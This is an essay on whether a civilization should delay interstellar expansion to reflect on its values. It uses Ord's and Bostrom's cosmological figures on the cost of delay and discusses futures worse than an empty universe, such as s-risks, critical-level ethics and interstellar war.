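# Expanding into Space Under Mistaken Values: Futures Worse Than Nothing and the Small Cost of Delay

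## The choice between launching now and waiting, and what a delay costs

Expansion is the settlement of other stars and galaxies on a scale that is hard or impossible to reverse. Nobody can do it yet. A civilization that could would have to choose between launching its first long-range spacecraft as soon as they were ready and waiting until it was surer of what it wanted a settled universe to contain. Since about 2018, some philosophers have defended a deliberate wait of this kind, which they call the long reflection. Their case depends on cosmology as much as on ethics. The reachable universe is shrinking, and each year of waiting puts a few more galaxies out of range. That loss is a tiny share of the whole, while an expansion with the wrong aims could turn out worse than no expansion at all.

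### Why a launch may be final

A civilization that changed its mind after launching ships to distant galaxies could still send them new instructions, because radio signals travel faster than spacecraft. Even if it changed its mind 1,000 years after the launch, its message could reach nearly every galaxy the ships would ever settle. The settlers might not act on the message, though, and in most cases the senders would never find out. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out how far causes can travel in an expanding universe. Ships that go further than half the greatest distance light can cover from Earth can never return, and no signal they send from there can reach Earth. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so for ships travelling close to the speed of light, about seven-eighths of the galaxies they could reach are too far away for anyone at home ever to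 learn what the settlers did.

Enforcement is harder still. On Earth, a government can make people within its borders keep their contracts. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-term future, points out that cosmic distances and travel times make such a central authority much harder to establish.

A careful civilization might build its probes to obey later corrections from home. This possibility is probably the best reason to doubt that expansion has to be irreversible. But the mechanism would have to keep working for billions of years, through successive generations of settlements, and Ord lists drifting values among the problems that any civilization that old would face. It seems safest to treat expansion as generally hard to reverse and sometimes impossible to reverse.

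### What it means for values to be mistaken

Mistaken values are aims that steer an expansion towards something other than what is good. This definition is enough for moral realists, who hold that ethical questions have answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny that there are such answers, but they can still call a civilization's aims mistaken if they differ from the aims it would endorse after full reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of waiting, draws a parallel with beauty, arguing that a person can doubt that beauty is objective and still expect careful thought to produce a more beautiful universe than carelessness would.

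The anti-realist version has a weakness. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges 2026) adopts the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that no procedure for reflecting is privileged over the others. The same person might want different things after a century of debate than after a century of meditation, and no fact settles which result counts. For an anti-realist, then, a mistake is a mistake only relative to some way of reflecting that the civilization has chosen to trust. This makes the idea of a mistake weaker but still meaningful, since some present aims would probably fail under any procedure that people were likely to choose.

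The evidence that present values are mistaken is mostly historical. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that settlers a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and settlers sixty years ago might have spread segregation. It suggests factory farming and the suffering of wild animals as possible errors today. The inference from past errors to present ones is inconclusive, because a civilization may already have corrected its worst mistakes. But anyone who rejects it needs a reason to think this generation is the first to get everything important right. The essay *The most important thing we'll ever do* goes further, arguing that utopia requires the right answer to every important moral question, and that one wrong answer can lose nearly all of the value.

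Some errors would not look like cruelty to the people who made them. Totalists value a population by adding up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists first subtract a fixed threshold from the welfare of each person. Suppose the threshold is 1 and totalist settlers fill the universe with N people, each with welfare 0.5. Totalists would value the result at +0.5N, but critical-level theorists would value it at −0.5N, because each life falls 0.5 below the threshold. If the critical-level theorists are right, the settlers would have done better not to expand, even though they carried out their plan perfectly.

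### A scale for futures

That example, like every comparison between launching and waiting, needs a zero point. Let 0 be the value of the empty future, a reachable universe with no beings whose lives go well or badly. Let 1 be the value of the best attainable future, in which a civilization launches today and does as well as physics and wisdom allow. A future worth 0.5 is half as good as the best one. A future below 0 has negative value, meaning that the bad in it outweighs the good and an empty universe would have been better.

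A future with a value of −1 is as bad as the best future is good, and the definition allows values below −1. How far below zero a future falls depends on how bad its contents are and how much weight suffering gets against happiness, and people disagree about both.

### Bostrom's argument

The modern discussion began with the losses from delay, on the assumption that the futures worth considering are all better than nothing. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) calculates how many lives never come about because nobody has yet settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It estimates that the supercluster has 10^13 stars, that advanced technology could draw 10^42 operations per second of computing power from each, and that a human brain performs at most about 10^17. One star could then run 10^25 simulated minds at once, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life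 lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives. A century has roughly 3 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which the paper rounds to 10^29.

For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with biological humans. Assuming 10^10 people around each star, every second of delay still loses more than 10^13 potential lives.

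Bostrom argued that safety matters more than speed, even though numbers of this size seem to favor hurrying. Safer technology affects whether settlement happens at all, while faster technology affects only when it begins. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any realistic delay would last years or decades. He defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that either wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, and he concluded that lowering this risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. One way to get this figure is to suppose that the supercluster's resources run down evenly over a billion years, so that waiting 10 million years loses 1 percent of them. If the resources last longer, the acceptable delay is longer too.

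Bostrom explicitly assumes that the lives in question would be worthwhile. He calls this a weak assumption because most people think current human lives are worthwhile, and because a civilization advanced enough to settle a supercluster would likely be able to provide at least minimally good conditions. The second reason concerns only ability, and a civilization with mistaken values might be able to make lives go well but use its resources for something else.

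Without the assumption, we no longer know whether the 10^29 lives per second are a loss or lives that are better not created. Safety also becomes harder to define, because it requires more than making sure that settlement eventually happens. Bostrom's definition of existential risk partly covers this, since an expansion with bad aims could permanently curtail what a civilization might have achieved. But his calculation treats a failure to settle as the worst case, even though that failure scores about 0 on the scale above and an expansion can score lower.

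### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

Bostrom used one supercluster and a rough timescale. Ord's figures cover everything that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach.

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today will therefore never reach the most distant galaxies. The furthest galaxy it can reach is now 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year, because light that leaves a year later never makes up the distance it would have covered in that year.

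Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so a small proportional loss of radius costs three times that proportion in volume:

share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) = 1 / 5.5 billion

That is the source of Ord's figure of about one part in 5 billion. Applied to 20 billion galaxies it gives between three and four a year, which Ord states as about three. For longer delays he gives these losses:

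| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

For delays of up to about 100 million years, the loss grows in proportion to the delay. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, are still within reach.

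Slower ships barely change the percentages. A ship that maintains a tenth of the speed of light can travel only a tenth as far as light and reach a thousandth of the volume, but this smaller sphere shrinks in the same proportion as the larger one. Ord finds that the results hold for speeds from about 2 percent of light speed upwards. They depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on this model, and that replacing it with a model without acceleration would require a new analysis.

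Waiting shrinks the sphere that can be reached, and it also wastes the energy of stars that burn in the meantime. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares its name with Bostrom's paper, gives a rough check, credited to Paul Christiano, that covers both losses. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so one would not expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year, and astronomers' observations seem to fit this. Ord's timetable for travel also suggests that a delay of a few thousand years would make little difference. Even at light speed, reaching half of the available galaxies would take 30 billion years, and new stars will go on forming for at least a trillion years.

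### Why the share matters more than the number

Three galaxies a year means thousands of stars every second. Ord grants that losses on this scale are beyond normal comprehension, and then argues that for most purposes the relative scale is the one that matters. A little algebra shows why. Let v be the value a civilization can expect from launching now, and suppose for the moment that v is positive. Let c be the share of galaxies lost during a wait, and g the gain in expected value that the wait would bring if no galaxies were lost. Waiting does better when

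(1 − c)(v + g) > v

which is the same as g > cv / (1 − c). Since v cannot exceed 1 and c is minute, a gain only a hair larger than c is always enough. The number of galaxies appears nowhere. In a universe ten times as large, a year's delay would lose ten times as many galaxies, and ten times as many would benefit from whatever the civilization had learned in that year.

By the same reasoning, Ord finds that a one-year delay is worthwhile if it adds one part in 5 billion to the speed of spacecraft, the chance of surviving until the launch date, or the quality of what the civilization does in each galaxy. His figures also suggest that Bostrom was cautious in accepting a delay of about 10 million years to reduce risk by one percentage point. The affectable universe takes about 50 million years to lose 1 percent of its volume.

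The proportional measure works only because the benefit of waiting is spread over all the galaxies. Better values improve every settlement. If the benefit were limited to one planet, as with a cheaper launch, the loss of three galaxies a year would far outweigh it.

The argument that delay does little harm also fails for people who care mostly about those now alive. Bostrom discusses a person-affecting utilitarian, who cares about existing people and those who will exist anyway, and who does not regard a life that never begins as a loss. If nobody now alive could live long enough to benefit from settlement, the launch date hardly matters to her. But Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of that much life extension below about 1 percent. With such a chance, living people have an enormous stake in settlement, and if it were delayed by a few decades, many of them could die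 before they benefit. The person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe, and speed regains much of its importance.

Discounting the future has a similar effect. At a rate of 1 percent a year, waiting a century removes about 63 percent of the value of everything that comes after it, whatever happens to the galaxies. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting in ethics, as Bostrom notes, and the case for waiting a long time is largely addressed to people who agree with them.

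### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for using a delay is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, having reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, works out what is valuable before doing anything ambitious and irreversible with the universe. *Long reflection*, another Effective Altruism Forum reference entry, lists how long supporters have suggested this period should last. Ord wrote of centuries or more. The figure was tens of thousands of years in a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and the philosopher William MacAskill once mentioned a million.

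More recent estimates are much shorter because they assume machines will do much of the thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a century of progress compressed into a decade. *For A Deep Reflection* builds on their work and suggests that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000 years. Torges has the impression that some people in the field now take estimates of weeks or months seriously.

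Torges himself, in the full essay published by Forethought, thinks this treats two activities as one. The first is learning, which AI could speed up enormously wherever there are facts to find. The second, which he calls becoming, is a change in a person's values that comes from living through the process of reflection. Suppose a perfectly reliable machine tells someone that after long reflection she would want to fill the universe with a particular crystalline structure. She now knows where her reflection would lead, but she still doesn't want the crystals. She could hand the decision over to the machine, but she would have to choose whether it should serve her present values or the ones she would eventually reach, and the machine cannot make that choice for her. Moral realism removes only part of the difficulty, since a person can learn a moral truth and remain unmoved by it. Torges thinks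 people could finish reflecting within months only if they delegated nearly all of it, and that those who insist on going through it themselves may need thousands of years.

Who is right makes very little difference to how many galaxies can be reached. At Ord's rate, a 10-year delay loses one part in 500 million, or about 30 galaxies out of 20 billion. A 1,000-year delay loses one part in 5 million, or about 3,000 galaxies, and even a 10,000-year delay loses only one part in 500,000. By Bostrom's method of counting, a 10-year delay also forgoes 10^37 potential lives in the local supercluster alone. Both descriptions are correct, but for someone who wants the whole to go as well as possible, only the share lost bears on whether the delay was worth it. The length of a reflection matters much more to the people living through it and to their chances of reaching the end.

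### The asymmetry argument

These pieces combine into an argument for waiting:

1. A delay costs little. Ten years forfeit about one part in 500 million of the attainable value, and 1,000 years about one part in 5 million.
2. Launching is hard or impossible to reverse, whereas a civilization that waits can still launch later.
3. An expansion under mistaken values can produce a negative-valued future.
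4. Waiting, if the civilization spends the time on reflection, lowers the chance that it launches under mistaken values.
5. Therefore the civilization should wait.

Premise 1 is the strongest, at least for people who do not discount the future and who care about more than the present generation. Premise 2 makes the two possible mistakes unequal. A civilization that spends 1,000 years checking its values, only to find they were good all along, has lost one part in 5 million. If it launches with bad values instead, it may have no way to put things right.

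The argument has some force even without premise 3. If a mistaken expansion were worth 0.1 and a good one 1, nine-tenths of the value would still depend on getting the values right, and a delay would still lose very little. If some futures are worse than nothing, a mistake can lose more than the whole value of the best outcome. Such futures also contradict the assumption, which many people find natural, that a badly settled universe is at least better than an empty one. Someone who holds that assumption can accept all of Ord's figures and still see much less danger in launching early.

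Premise 4 is the least certain, and as stated above it is too weak to support the conclusion. The reduction in the chance of error has to be large enough to outweigh the loss from waiting. If we count only the galaxies lost, and mistaken values lead to a future worth 0 and good values to a future worth 1, a wait of 1,000 years needs to lower the chance of error by only about one in 5 million. That is a very modest thing to expect of 1,000 years of thought, but it is not guaranteed. A reader who commented on *For A Deep Reflection* objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against experience, in morality as elsewhere, and recommended reflecting while expanding. The worry is fair, but reflecting while expanding would work only if distant settlements could still be corrected, and under premise 2 they could not be. A civilization can also try out ways of living on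 a few nearby worlds without sending anything to other galaxies.

The argument also treats a civilization as a single decision-maker. The economist Robin Hanson, in passages reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, objects that many small choices routinely add up to changes that are impractical to undo, and that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Such coordination might itself lock in a bad future. The premises also leave out the chance that civilization goes extinct while it waits. Even at 0.1 percent per decade, the figure the *Astronomical waste* entry uses as an illustration, the expected loss from extinction would be about 500,000 times the loss from the galaxies that become unreachable in the same ten years.

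## What makes a future worse than an empty one

A future worse than an empty one has a value below zero, but that description doesn't specify how far below. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure differences in value by comparing gambles. They call a near-best future more than twice as good as another future if a coin flip between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than the other future for certain. The same method works below zero. If an empty universe is worth 0 and the best attainable future is worth 1, a future is worth −1 when a coin flip between it and the best future is exactly as good as an empty universe. It is worth −0.5 when the gamble breaks even with only a one-in-three chance of the best future, since 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0.

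The empty future is only a zero point. It doesn't describe what would happen if nobody launched, because a universe without settlers from Earth would still contain the animals on Earth and perhaps other civilizations.

### Bad futures that still beat nothing

People often confuse negative value with other ways the future could go badly. The judgments below assume that happiness and suffering of equal intensity count equally, and that any life with more good than bad adds value.

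| Future | Worse than empty? | Existential catastrophe? | Astronomical suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies suddenly | No, about equal | Yes | No |
| 100 billion very happy people at any time, and never more | No | Arguably | No |
| Art, science and play disappear, but nobody suffers | Probably not | Yes | No |
| 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones | No | No | Yes |
| 10^35 unhappy beings and 10^25 happy ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

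The 100 billion happy people come from a scenario that Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. Its people are free, war has ended, and animals hardly suffer. But a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a civilization confined to one solar system, so a utopia that stayed small might score barely above 0. Someone who wants as much value as possible should find it almost as disappointing as extinction, but still shouldn't prefer an empty universe. Many warnings about how easily the future could go wrong are about losses of this kind. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the present world is a moral catastrophe from many points of view, but add that this doesn't make it worse than extinction.

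Bostrom defines existential catastrophe by how much of its potential a civilization loses, regardless of how good or bad the rest of its future is. In the table's third future, from Gottlieb's *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), learning and recreation vanish so gradually that later generations never know what they missed. They have lost nearly everything worth having, but they don't suffer. A permanently negative future is always an existential catastrophe if something better was attainable, but most existential catastrophes, including extinction, leave a future whose value is about zero or higher.

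An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) uses the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones to show that an s-risk need not be an existential risk. The unhappy beings outnumber the people now alive by about a quadrillion to one. Yet there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, so if every life counts as +1 or −1, the suffering reduces the total by one part in ten billion. This future would be worse than an empty one only if an unhappy life counted for more than ten billion happy ones, which some people who give suffering priority would accept.

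Gottlieb uses a different definition. Any large expansion will increase suffering, simply because more beings can suffer, so he reserves the term "suffering catastrophe" for futures in which lives are on the whole vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. The case above doesn't meet that definition. On either definition, evidence that a settled universe would contain astronomical suffering is not yet evidence that it would be worse than nothing. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) thinks that space colonization would probably increase total suffering, but he states that this judgement leaves out happiness.

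### Disagreement about where zero lies

Totalists and critical-level theorists could agree about every life in a settled universe and still disagree about whether it was better than nothing. If c is the critical theorists' threshold, or critical level, they value a population of N people at

V = N × (average welfare − c)

Totalism is the special case in which c is 0. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* compares one person with welfare 5 and a group of three people with welfare 2 each. For a totalist, the single person scores 5 and the group 6. With a critical level of 4, the single person scores 1 and the group −6. All three have lives that are good for them, but on this view it would have been better if none of them had existed.

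Expansion multiplies N and leaves the sign alone, so each extra galaxy filled with such lives would widen the gap between the two verdicts.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on a critical-level view, a future might also have negative value if its beings are happy but very short-lived, such as digital minds that run for one task and then shut down. A totalist values 100 units of happiness the same however they are divided among lives. But if the critical level is 4, those units are worth 100 − 4 = 96 in a single long life and 100 × (1 − 4) = −300 when divided equally among 100 brief lives.

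Critical-level views appeal to people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion, totalism's implication that for any number of wonderful lives, enough lives barely worth living would be better. But a positive critical level has a strange implication of its own, the Sadistic Conclusion, that creating a horrible life can be better than creating many good ones. If the level is 4, one horrible life at −100 contributes −104, while 53 mildly good lives at 2 contribute −106 in total, so it would be better to create the horrible life. Thornley also objects that the pain of a hangnail can move a long and eventful life from just above the level to just below it, after which no number of such lives is worth creating.

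Some philosophers replace the single level with a range, which leaves some futures neither better than an empty universe, nor worse, nor equally good. If the range runs from 0 to 4, for example, a universe of lives at 2 scores above zero when measured against the bottom of the range and below zero against the top.

People who value untouched nature also challenge the zero point, because they think an empty universe already contains something good. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist views on which the best outcome might be to keep most of the cosmos as a nature preserve. Gottlieb replies that a sterile planet has no welfare and can't hold rights, but accepts that some ways of treating such a planet would be grotesque.

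### How mistaken values could lead below zero

Mistaken values make a universe worse than an empty one only if some beings suffer and their suffering outweighs whatever good the rest of the universe contains. Most of the routes that follow have plausible early steps, but it is much more doubtful that the suffering would outweigh the good.

Gottlieb points out that factory farms hurt animals because people want cheap meat and this is the cheapest way to produce it, not because farmers enjoy the animals' pain. Space settlers could cause suffering for similar reasons on a far larger scale. Althaus and Gloor imagine a powerful AI, indifferent to suffering, that builds fleets of worker robots, factories, and simulations of Earth's past. It would use minds that suffer if they did any of this work slightly better. Tomasik adds "suffering subroutines", learning programs useful enough to run in vast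 numbers and similar enough to the brain's pain systems that they might suffer.

This route fails if the cheapest process is painless. Gottlieb hopes this will happen with meat, because laboratories may learn to grow it more cheaply than farms can, and livestock would be impractical in a space colony. Althaus and Gloor admit that an indifferent process could also create happy minds by accident. But they argue that far more arrangements of matter amount to strong suffering than to something people would value highly, so accidents should more often be bad. Their argument seems right for friendship or understanding but is less convincing for simple pleasure, which may be no harder to produce than simple pain.

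How settlers use their other resources matters just as much. Suppose 1 percent of resources go to minds that suffer as a by-product. The future is far better than an empty one if the other 99 percent support equally intense happiness, but worse if they go into machinery that feels nothing, because then nothing good offsets the suffering.

Settlers might also be wrong about which of their machines can feel. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which people own digital beings as they now own software, and AI advisors with biased training reassure the owners that these beings are mere tools. This future is worse than nothing only if the beings are conscious and most of their lives are bad. A digital worker without rights may have a fairly pleasant life that could have been much better, and a universe full of such workers would be disappointing but not worse than an empty one. Settlers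 could instead make the opposite error and fill every galaxy with unfeeling machines that they believe are joyful, which would leave a future worth about 0.

Wild animals could spread if settlers made other planets habitable or sent out capsules of living cells to seed them. Tomasik expects this to multiply suffering, because most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. The argument could fail if their lives are not bad on balance, or if too few animals would spread to matter much. Tomasik himself expects that making a planet habitable would take thousands of years, by which time digital minds would probably have made it unnecessary. He also notes that life on planets captures only a tiny fraction of the energy of its stars. Animals are therefore more likely to make a future worse than an empty one if people simulate nature on a huge scale, for science or because they find it beautiful.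 The philosopher David Pearce has proposed missions to relieve the suffering of animals on other worlds. Tomasik doubts that they would have much effect, since nobody has found any such animals and many people would want to leave them alone.

Sadism and retribution differ from all of these because the suffering is the goal, so a painless substitute would not satisfy it, however easy it was to provide. Gottlieb separates sadists from ideologues, who cause suffering because they believe they are doing right. Retribution probably belongs with ideology, since people who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer can regard a punishment as an achievement. Moorhouse and MacAskill list cruel punishments among the wrongs that past societies often failed to recognise. A civilization that could run minds indefinitely could remove the limit that death now sets on a sentence. To make the future worse than an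 empty one, though, the punishers would need enormous numbers of victims or extraordinarily intense suffering, and they would have to control a large share of the settled universe or persuade those who did. A minority of punishers could easily cause astronomical suffering while the future's total value stayed positive.

The idea of a near miss is that almost-right values could be more dangerous than wildly wrong ones. Settlers who want a universe of rich, humanlike lives will create enormous numbers of feeling minds, and a single error in how they design those lives could affect every one of them. Tomasik gives this some support by suggesting that computations under human influence would be closer both to what people most value and to what they most disvalue. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a possible example in which a society lets some suffering persist out of respect for autonomy, but suffering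 matters far more than its leaders think.

But near misses usually just make the future less valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of many factors, so a low score on one can ruin an otherwise excellent result. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't make a positive total negative. To make the future worse than an empty one, an error has to turn lives that settlers meant to be good into bad ones, and settlers who care how lives go would have a fair chance of noticing. Values that miss by more are not clearly safer, either. Tomasik thinks that even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would do science and might experiment on sentient creatures. He expects some machines of this sort to cause much more suffering than a humane AI would, and others less.

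### War between distant settlements

Torres, who writes on existential risk, argued in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* that settling space would lead to terrible wars, and summarised the argument in the magazine *Nautilus* the same year. Settlers on different worlds would grow apart, partly through natural selection but mainly through deliberate changes to their bodies and brains. Eventually they would become separate species with their own emotions, languages and ideologies, and would be unable to judge one another's intentions. Some might doubt that the others were conscious at all. Each species would arm itself in case of attack, and its neighbours would wonder whether the weapons were for defence. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can cause a war that none of the parties wants.

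In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes proposed preventing war through a state powerful enough to keep everyone else from fighting. Torres argued that no such authority could work between the stars. Gliese 581, a nearby star, is about 20 light years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take some 80 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back. A police force that slow could do nothing about an attack. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kohler, based on the history of large empires, that a government can reach about six light-months from its centre. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so by that estimate even the first settlement outside the solar system would be out of reach.

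Torres didn't expect deterrence to keep the peace either. With billions of species, the victim of an attack might never learn who launched it, and new weapons are often developed before defences against them. The *Futures* paper concluded that, for colonization, "the longer the delay, the better".

Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, disputed nearly every step of Torres's argument. He argued that aggression and favoritism towards kin come from natural selection, and that beings who had moved beyond biological evolution would have lost these motives. He also thought that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. An invader would have to send forces across light years against people who knew the territory and could destroy most of what was worth taking, while billions of undefended stars offered the same resources without a fight. In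 response to Torres's point about weapons that could destroy a galaxy, he calculated that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take as much energy as is contained in the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. Even with that much energy, it would take tens of millions of years.

His remaining objections concern what would follow if Torres were right. People who modify their minds and bodies will become more diverse on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach, so an argument against diversity in space would also justify suppressing it at home. And if humans stayed home, other civilizations might settle the galaxy instead, perhaps with worse values. In Tomasik's simple example, if human expansion were worth −0.5 and alien expansion −1, human expansion would be less bad than staying home only if the chance of aliens otherwise settling the galaxy were above one half. If there were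 also a 50 percent chance that human expansion stopped being guided by humane values and was worth −1 as well, that threshold would rise to three-quarters. But this example compares expanding with never expanding, and waiting 1,000 years would give aliens very little extra time.

Ćirković argues persuasively that plunder makes little sense when empty stars are so plentiful. His argument about motives is less persuasive, because the security dilemma needs only fear and uncertainty, and a perfectly calm being can have reasons for both. The most important question is whether destroying a distant settlement is easier than defending one. His case that defenders have the advantage is mainly about invasion, but a neighbour who strikes first out of fear doesn't need to capture anything. John Danaher, who reconstructed the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions,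 thought that isolated colonies with no shared resources would have less to fight about. He also noted that the argument shows only that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war without a central authority, not that one is likely.

Even a likely war might not make the future negative. In Nautilus, Torres's main worry is annihilation, and a war that kills everyone leaves an empty universe, which is worth 0 from then on. In one scenario in the *Futures* paper, colonists try to end suffering by killing every creature capable of it. If they succeeded, they would also leave the universe at 0. War would make the total negative only if the suffering lasted and outweighed the good of more peaceful periods and places. Torres did predict a "perpetual anxiety" among civilizations that weren't fighting, and argued that with so many beings around, someone somewhere would run simulations full of agony. Ćirković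 answered that so many beings would produce good simulations too. That is a fair reply for anyone who weighs good and bad simulations equally, but he is wrong to claim that the good ones would offset the bad on even the most suffering-averse theories, because some of those theories allow no offsetting.

### Which routes better values would close

Retribution, sadism and the spread of wild animals depend most directly on mistaken values, as does cheap production when the producers know that their methods cause suffering and don't care enough to change them. A civilization that understood how much suffering matters, and acted on it, would have little reason to export predators or build hells. If waiting improves a civilization's values, it should reduce these risks the most.

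Even people with excellent values could be mistaken about which machines feel if they had a false theory of consciousness. Waiting would help with this only if they used the time to study the science and philosophy of mind as well as ethics. Near misses are also partly a technical problem, because a civilization might work out exactly what it wanted and then build machines that pursued something slightly different.

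The danger of war would remain even if every expedition left home with the right values. Torres's argument depends on distance and on changes that happen after launch, so waiting longer postpones the danger without removing its cause. Good values can even make a faction vulnerable to threats. Althaus and Gloor point out that a ruthless faction in conflict with a compassionate one can try to get its way by threatening to create suffering, a threat that works only because the compassionate side cares.

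People with the right values also might not be in charge. Tomasik expects competition to favor whoever expands most efficiently, and he doubts that a civilization could keep its goals stable while repeatedly redesigning itself. Knowing the right answer may not be enough either. He observes that many brilliant people know how much suffering meat causes and eat it anyway. To address these dangers before launching, a civilization would have to find ways to control its machines and keep its settlements at peace over interstellar distances, and it could learn neither from moral reflection alone.

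## How likely and how large the negative outcomes are

The danger of launching under mistaken values depends on how likely negative-valued futures are and how far below zero they fall. If the best future is worth 1, a 60 percent chance of a future worth −0.001 would hardly matter, but a 2 percent chance of one worth −1 would matter a good deal.

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely the negative outcomes are or how large they would be. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked in 2011 whether the good in all of history, including the future, would outweigh the bad. He leaned towards yes, but Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes Parfit's discussion as brief and inconclusive. Later writers have offered longer arguments and a few numerical estimates, nearly all of them personal judgements.

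### Extrapolating from the present

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) ask whether preventing human extinction improves the long-run future. That depends largely on whether a settled universe would be better than an empty one, so they begin by imagining today's world spread across space.

Most people report being fairly content with their lives. Most farmed animals live in factory farms, where their lives are probably bad. Wild animals are harder to judge, but most small ones die young, and there are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every person. The total therefore depends on how much an insect counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz found that the settled universe came out positive when they weighted animals by their number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. If an insect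 has a millionth as many neurons as a person, it counts as a millionth of a person under the first method and a thousandth under the second. Several other inputs were guesses that could also flip the sign.

We can't find out which weighting is correct by observing insects, so this approach can't resolve much. It also assumes that settlers will resemble us and take our animals with them.

### The argument from intentions

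The more influential argument for optimism starts from what powerful people in the future will want for others. They might want what we would want after careful reflection, things we would find neither good nor bad, or exactly what we would most like to prevent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is by far the least likely. Future people who reflect will have more time and knowledge than we have, so on average their conclusions should be closer to our own reflective ones than to the opposite. The aims of those who don't reflect may drift, but there are so many possible aims that a random one, such as making paperclips, will almost certainly be unrelated to ours rather than opposed to them.

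Human behaviour gives this some support. Societies forbid people to hurt one another far more often than they require people to help. If 5 percent of a population wants to hurt some group and the rest object, the rest can pass laws that stop most of the 5 percent from acting. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most of the harm people do today comes from indifference or laziness and very little from malice, though they admit this is hard to quantify.

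Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, holds that the goodness of a world depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it good, even if that effort is small. Part of the reason is that a mind designed purely for joy could waste much less energy than a human does. Only about a fifth of the energy a human body uses goes to the brain, and only some of that produces conscious experience. A small deliberate effort might therefore create enough good to outweigh a large amount of accidental harm.

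Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect good futures to lie much further above zero than bad ones lie below it, so their argument doesn't depend on most futures being good. In the good futures, people use vast resources for what is valuable, while in the bad ones, selfish or indifferent people use almost everything for things that don't matter either way. Someone who accepts this can think the future will probably be slightly negative and still expect it to be very good on average.

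In an estimate of whether settlers might relieve suffering elsewhere, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that 40 times as much effort would go into good as into bad, and they call their inputs "wild guesses". DiGiovanni, in a 2021 critique of their essay, would allow a ratio of 10 to 1 at most. Neither ratio comes from data, but changing 40 to 10 is enough to reverse the estimate's conclusion.

The argument also requires benevolent people to keep some control, but competition might favour rivals who care only about growth. Christiano answers that competition rewards patience more than selfishness, since altruists who care about the distant future have good reason to gather resources now and spend them later. Shulman, another researcher on the long-term future, adds that in a race to settle space such altruists would be only slightly slower than people who want nothing but expansion. DiGiovanni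 replies that patient people need not be kind, since a sadist can plan for the long term, as can a dictator who expects medicine to keep him alive indefinitely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote a simpler doubt from Tomasik, who notes that humane values have only mild control over the present and would find it surprising if they had much more in the far future.

Brauner later wrote, in answer to a critic, that he had never given the argument from intentions much weight. He thought the essay's other arguments were stronger, for instance that aliens might settle the universe if humans died out, or that work against extinction also promotes peace and coordination. But those are reasons to avoid extinction, which a civilization can also do if it waits before launching. Someone deciding when to launch therefore has to rely more on the argument from intentions than Brauner did.

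### Harm that nobody intends

Settlers may do a great deal of harm as a by-product, even if hardly anyone wants to do harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that slavery and factory farming did more harm to the victims than good to anyone else. But they assume that an indifferent owner's effects on sentient machines used as tools are random and cancel out on average.

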